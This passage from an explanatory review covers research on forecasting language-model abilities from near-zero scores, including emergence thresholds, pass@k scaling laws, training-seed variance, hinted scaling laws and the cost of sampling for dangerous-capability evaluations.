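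The reason some tasks have a threshold is less clear. Performance on RACE, a reading test with a multiple-choice format similar to MMLU's, improved from the start, so the format alone can't explain the threshold. Du and colleagues suspect that MMLU is harder because it requires outside knowledge, while RACE provides a passage that contains the answer.

A flat average can also hide changes that cancel out. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a 2024 analysis by Wu and Lo, who sorted MMLU questions into ten levels of difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions first fell and then rose, while scores on easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. Over part of the range these changes offset each other, so the overall score looked flat. Adding more questions would have measured that score more accurately but would not have revealed the changes beneath it, as sorting by difficulty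 did.

The threshold on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, is less decisive than the one on MMLU. Its 1,319 problems are not multiple-choice, and Du and colleagues scored the final answers only by exact match. A model with a 0.1% chance of success on each problem would have a 27% chance of getting every problem wrong. The solutions also take several steps, which alone could make steady progress look abrupt. Sampling each problem thousands of times could reveal rare successes, but many answers are small whole numbers, so researchers would have to separate real solutions from lucky guesses.

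Later experiments also weakened the claim that loss determines when an ability appears. According to the survey, Elhady and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 further on Basque text, one with some English mixed in. Both reached almost the same loss on Basque. The copy trained with English then gained eight points on multiple-choice tests within 2,000 training steps, while the other never made a similar gain.

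Zhao and colleagues (2026), also described in the survey, repeated the last part of a model's training 80 times with different random seeds. Near the threshold, the runs split into a group that did well on MMLU and a group that failed, even under a continuous metric. The probability that a run succeeded rose smoothly with scale. A graph with one run per model size can therefore jump or climb steadily depending on which runs it includes. The three large training runs of 2024 were too few to reveal such a split.

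## Forecasting large models from near-zero scores, 2025 to 2026

Hu and colleagues could measure success rates far below 1%, but the model they forecast had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest. To predict when an ability will become common, a developer has to forecast much further ahead, often to a model trained with a hundred or a thousand times more computing power. Several groups tested longer forecasts in 2025 and 2026, and their results suggest that measuring a tiny success rate precisely is often not enough to predict so far ahead.

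### How far pass rates extrapolate

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used Pythia, a public family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They included copies saved during training, so training compute varied by a factor of about 100,000 across the models. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training, roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens.

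Each model tried 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The plan was to draw at least 16,384 answers per problem. From these, the researchers estimated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, for k up to 10,000. They then fitted this law:

−ln(pass@k) = E + D/C^α

Here C is training compute, and E, D and α are constants fitted separately for each k. With k = 1 and E = 0, the law has the same shape as the 2023 formula for exact match, with compute in place of parameters. E is a limit that extra compute cannot remove. On GSM8K, E fell from about 2 at k = 1 to zero by about k = 100. An E of 2 implies that the success rate for a single attempt could never exceed 14%, however large the model. A model from another family, discussed below, scored 25.9% on GSM8K, so this limit must come from Pythia's training or from the fit.

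Schaeffer and colleagues tested the law's forecasts by fitting it to models trained with less compute and predicting the result for the model trained with the most, about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs. For k = 1 and k = 100, the forecasts were reliable only if the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. For k = 10,000, the limit was about 1.5 orders of magnitude. Even the reliable forecasts at small k were off by about 10% in the logarithm of the pass rate. If the true pass rate is 3%, an error of that size gives a forecast of 2.1% or 4.3%.

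The forecasts failed when they were fitted only to much smaller models, and low resolution is a poor explanation for this. With 128 problems and 16,384 answers to each, a model produces about two million answers, enough to detect an average success rate of around one in a million.

Two alternative laws did not forecast much better than the compute law. One, with separate terms for parameters and training tokens, matched the observed scores more closely but predicted the largest model's score about as well. The other used the probability a model gives to a reference solution. On GSM8K, its constants barely changed even when it was fitted only to models that used five orders of magnitude less compute than the target, but its forecasts were no more accurate overall. Anyone using it for a model that doesn't exist yet would first have to forecast that probability.

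The 2025 limit of two orders of magnitude comes from a single model family and is not universal. OpenAI had already used a law of the same form to predict GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval across about three orders of magnitude.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had models process an expert's solution to a task they could not yet solve, and recorded statistics at each token, such as how highly the model ranked the expert's choice. Forecasts based on these statistics had about half the error of existing methods, but they covered only an 18-fold increase in compute.

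### One training run per size

Some of the uncertainty comes from training itself. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models hundreds of times on the same data, in addition to their 80 MMLU runs. They changed only the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. They used 250 seeds for a counting task and 200 for addition. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on adding 40-digit numbers.

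At many model sizes, the addition runs split into a group that mostly failed and a group that mostly succeeded. On the counting task, one seed gave a sudden jump across model sizes and another gave a nearly straight line. For addition, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs both generally rose gradually with size. But highly accurate runs appeared abruptly at a threshold of three layers, or two attention heads per layer, which the researchers interpret as the minimum capacity for the task.

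Zhao and colleagues also scored the runs without exact match, by taking the highest loss on any token of each answer and averaging it over the test. The runs still split into two groups, so exact match did not create the split.

Fully training a large model repeatedly would have cost too much, so the MMLU experiment approximated it with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about 500 million parameters. The researchers replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random values, then trained the whole model further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs failed, scoring near zero, while the others scored 25% or more. The loss on the training text did not split this way.

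A score near zero on MMLU is far worse than guessing. The failed runs had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the split reflects format more than knowledge. All 80 runs also started from the same pretrained model, and full training runs might vary more or less. A smaller experiment avoided both problems by training models from scratch to turn English statements into questions. The three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy, while most of the six-layer models scored 100% and some scored zero.

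More test items cannot remove this kind of variation. If a developer trains R models of one size and tests each on its own n items, the variance of the average score is

B/R + S/(nR),

where B is the variance of the true success probability from run to run, and S is the average variance of a single scored answer within a run. Extra items shrink only the second term. Suppose 30% of runs at some size have a success probability of 60% and the rest have zero. The average is 18%, but a developer with one run will measure about 60% or zero, even with a million items.

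When training runs of the same size either succeed or fail, gradual change can also look sudden. If the chance of a successful run rises from 10% to 30%, 60% and 90% over four model sizes, the most likely result with one run per size is two failures followed by two successes. The insufficient-resolution argument treats a low score as a rough measurement of what models of that size can do. But if training outcomes split like this, a score of zero may come from an unlucky run, even if it is measured perfectly.

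### Giving small models part of the solution

In November 2026, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, proposed making a test easier until small models score well above zero, then using those scores to forecast performance on the original test. They gave models hints of adjustable strength H, where H = 0 is the original test, in three ways:

- Truncation puts the first part of a reference solution in the prompt. H is the fraction shown.
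- Masking puts the whole solution in the prompt but hides a randomly chosen fraction 1 − H of its words.
- Logit mixing brings in a stronger "teacher" model. Before choosing each token, it adds H times the teacher's logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities, to those of the model under test.

For truncation and masking, the researchers removed the final answer from the solutions so that models could not simply copy it.

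Accuracy rose smoothly with H, and a stronger hint acted much like a larger model. They described both effects with one law:

accuracy = max(F, G + (A − G) × σ(u log₁₀C + vH + w))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A and G are its upper and lower limits after rescaling, F is a floor on accuracy, and u, v and w are fitted constants. For model families without published compute figures, the number of parameters can replace C.

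If u is 1.5 and v is 6, a hint of 0.5 adds 3 to the expression in brackets, the same as a hundredfold increase in compute. Small models' scores with hints therefore cover a part of the curve that only much larger models reach without hints. To forecast a large model's score, the researchers fit the law to small models at every hint level, then enter the large model's compute and set H to zero.

The main test used Delphi, a series of models built for scaling research, with training compute from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. The largest model scored 25.9% on 256 GSM8K problems. With logit mixing, a law fitted only to models of at most 10^20 FLOPs predicted this score to within 3 percentage points, extrapolating across three orders of magnitude in compute. A standard law fitted to the same models' unhinted scores missed by 13 points, and still missed by 12 when the fit included models of up to 10^22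 FLOPs.

Across Delphi and several families of Qwen and Gemma models, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The tests were GSM8K, the American competition AIME, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions. Part of the reduction is due to how badly the standard law predicts when it has almost no data to fit. From two small Qwen2.5 models, it predicted nearly 100% on AIME for a model that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

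Some hints add no information. In one control, the evaluation gave the model the right answer with probability H, so any two models that scored zero without help got identical hinted scores. Van Adrichem and colleagues proved that the same is true of any hint whose effect depends only on the unhinted score. To be useful, a hint must reveal differences between models with the same unhinted score.

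The Delphi forecasts with logit mixing were also more accurate with more training runs. Their average error was 3.3 points when most compute levels had three training seeds, but 10.2 points with only the original seed at each level. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' warning about single runs. It also leaves some doubt about the headline result, because the 10^23 FLOP model was trained only once and a second run might have scored differently.

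The method has other limits. All three kinds of hint, as tested, relied on reference solutions. Logit mixing also needs a good teacher that divides text into the same tokens, and it forecast poorly for the Qwen and Gemma families when the teacher came from the same family. On Delphi, masking alone forecast too low over long distances and truncation alone forecast too high, so their average did well partly because the errors cancelled. Delphi was also the only family designed as a scaling series. The main comparison left out cases in which every model in a family scored zero, but a developer would need those cases to measure how often a warning system raises false alarms.

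### Nonzero scores without a trend

The Delphi results also show that nonzero success, the weakest of the three claims in the 2023 debate, can hold while predictable growth, the strongest, fails in practice. Without hints, every Delphi model below 10^22 FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K. With 64 answers per problem from each of three runs, this is roughly 250 to 1,000 correct answers at each compute level, so the scores are clearly above zero, but they gave no usable trend. The hinted law had a floor of 2.5%, above all of these scores, so the differences between them counted as uninformative. Some correct answers may also have been lucky guesses.

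A continuous metric did not solve the problem either. Van Adrichem and colleagues first forecast the loss on reference solutions, then converted it to accuracy. When they fitted both steps to small models only, the predicted accuracy stayed close to zero and was off by 16 to 24 points. The loss improved steadily, but the small models' scores did not show how low it had to fall before accuracy would start to rise.

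They also treated repeated sampling as a kind of hint, counting each doubling of k as one step. This generally improved on the standard law but did worse than averaging the truncation and masking forecasts. Rare successes therefore helped predict the performance of larger models, but less than partial solutions did.

A low success rate is also hard to interpret because it can mean different things. Suppose one model always answers 2% of the questions correctly and always fails the rest, while another has a 1% chance on every question. The first has the higher average accuracy, but with 50 attempts per question it still solves only 2% of the questions, while the second solves about 39%.

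Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven models by average accuracy on HLE, using 1,024 answers per question. The accuracies were between 1.7% and 3.0%. Ranking the same models by pass@50 gave an almost unrelated order, with a rank correlation of 0.05, meaning the two rankings agreed on 11 of the 21 pairs of models. On AIME, the two measures gave the same order. The HLE result means that even very precise measurement may not settle which of two weak models is closer to having an ability, because the answer depends on whether one counts reliable success on a few questions or occasional success on many.

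On long tasks, sampling may find no successes at all. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) studied coding tasks that require using tools over many steps. Base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants or agents, typically solve none of these tasks even after very many attempts, because they cannot use the tools reliably.

Yu and colleagues replayed a stronger agent's successful attempt up to just before the change that made the code pass its tests, then let a base model continue from there. They measured the share of tasks each of ten base models could finish within 16 tries. This ranked the models almost exactly as their fully trained versions ranked on a standard coding test, with a rank correlation of 0.988. The base models therefore differed in ways that did not show up in their zero scores. The experiment compared existing models and did not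 predict at what size a base model would succeed unaided.

### Warning of dangerous abilities

Van Adrichem and colleagues say that forecasts of test accuracy could help safety teams anticipate the scale at which models acquire dangerous abilities. They did not try hints on any safety evaluation but recommend doing so in future work. Such an evaluation would need verified solutions to the dangerous tasks, and they expect it to become harder to build tests that have these solutions but that the best models have not yet mastered.

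Cost is a serious obstacle to sampling more. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a cyberattack exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. Ruling out a success probability of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 failed attempts, which would cost $9 million to $15 million for one model on one exercise. School mathematics is far cheaper to sample. Schaeffer and colleagues put the cost of their GSM8K samples at more than $112,000, but their calculation uses 320,000 answers per problem where the text gives 32,000, so the correct minimum is probably nearer $11,000.

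Hints could reduce the number of answers needed to compare models. On AIME, one hinted answer per problem ranked seven weak models about as accurately as five unhinted answers did. Nobody has yet shown a similar reduction on long agent tasks, where each attempt costs the most.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate how often an existing model will do something rare, using fewer samples. The method takes most of its samples on the hardest problems and fits a distribution of success probabilities across the whole set. It predicts pass@k for large k more accurately than extending a straight line on a log-log graph. It assumes that every problem has some chance of success and that attempts are independent, so it does not cover an attacker who learns from each failure.

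In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model may receive billions a day. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce harmful output, then extrapolate from the riskiest ones to much larger numbers of queries. Their forecasts for the single riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the researchers warn that underestimates give developers a false sense of security.

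Both methods forecast what a model will do over more attempts or queries, so neither can predict whether the next, larger model will have a new ability. Even a good forecast for a larger base model could miss gains from later training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that base models score far below the level that further training can reach on mathematics and instruction following. They also found that a base model trained with more compute sometimes scores lower than one trained with less.
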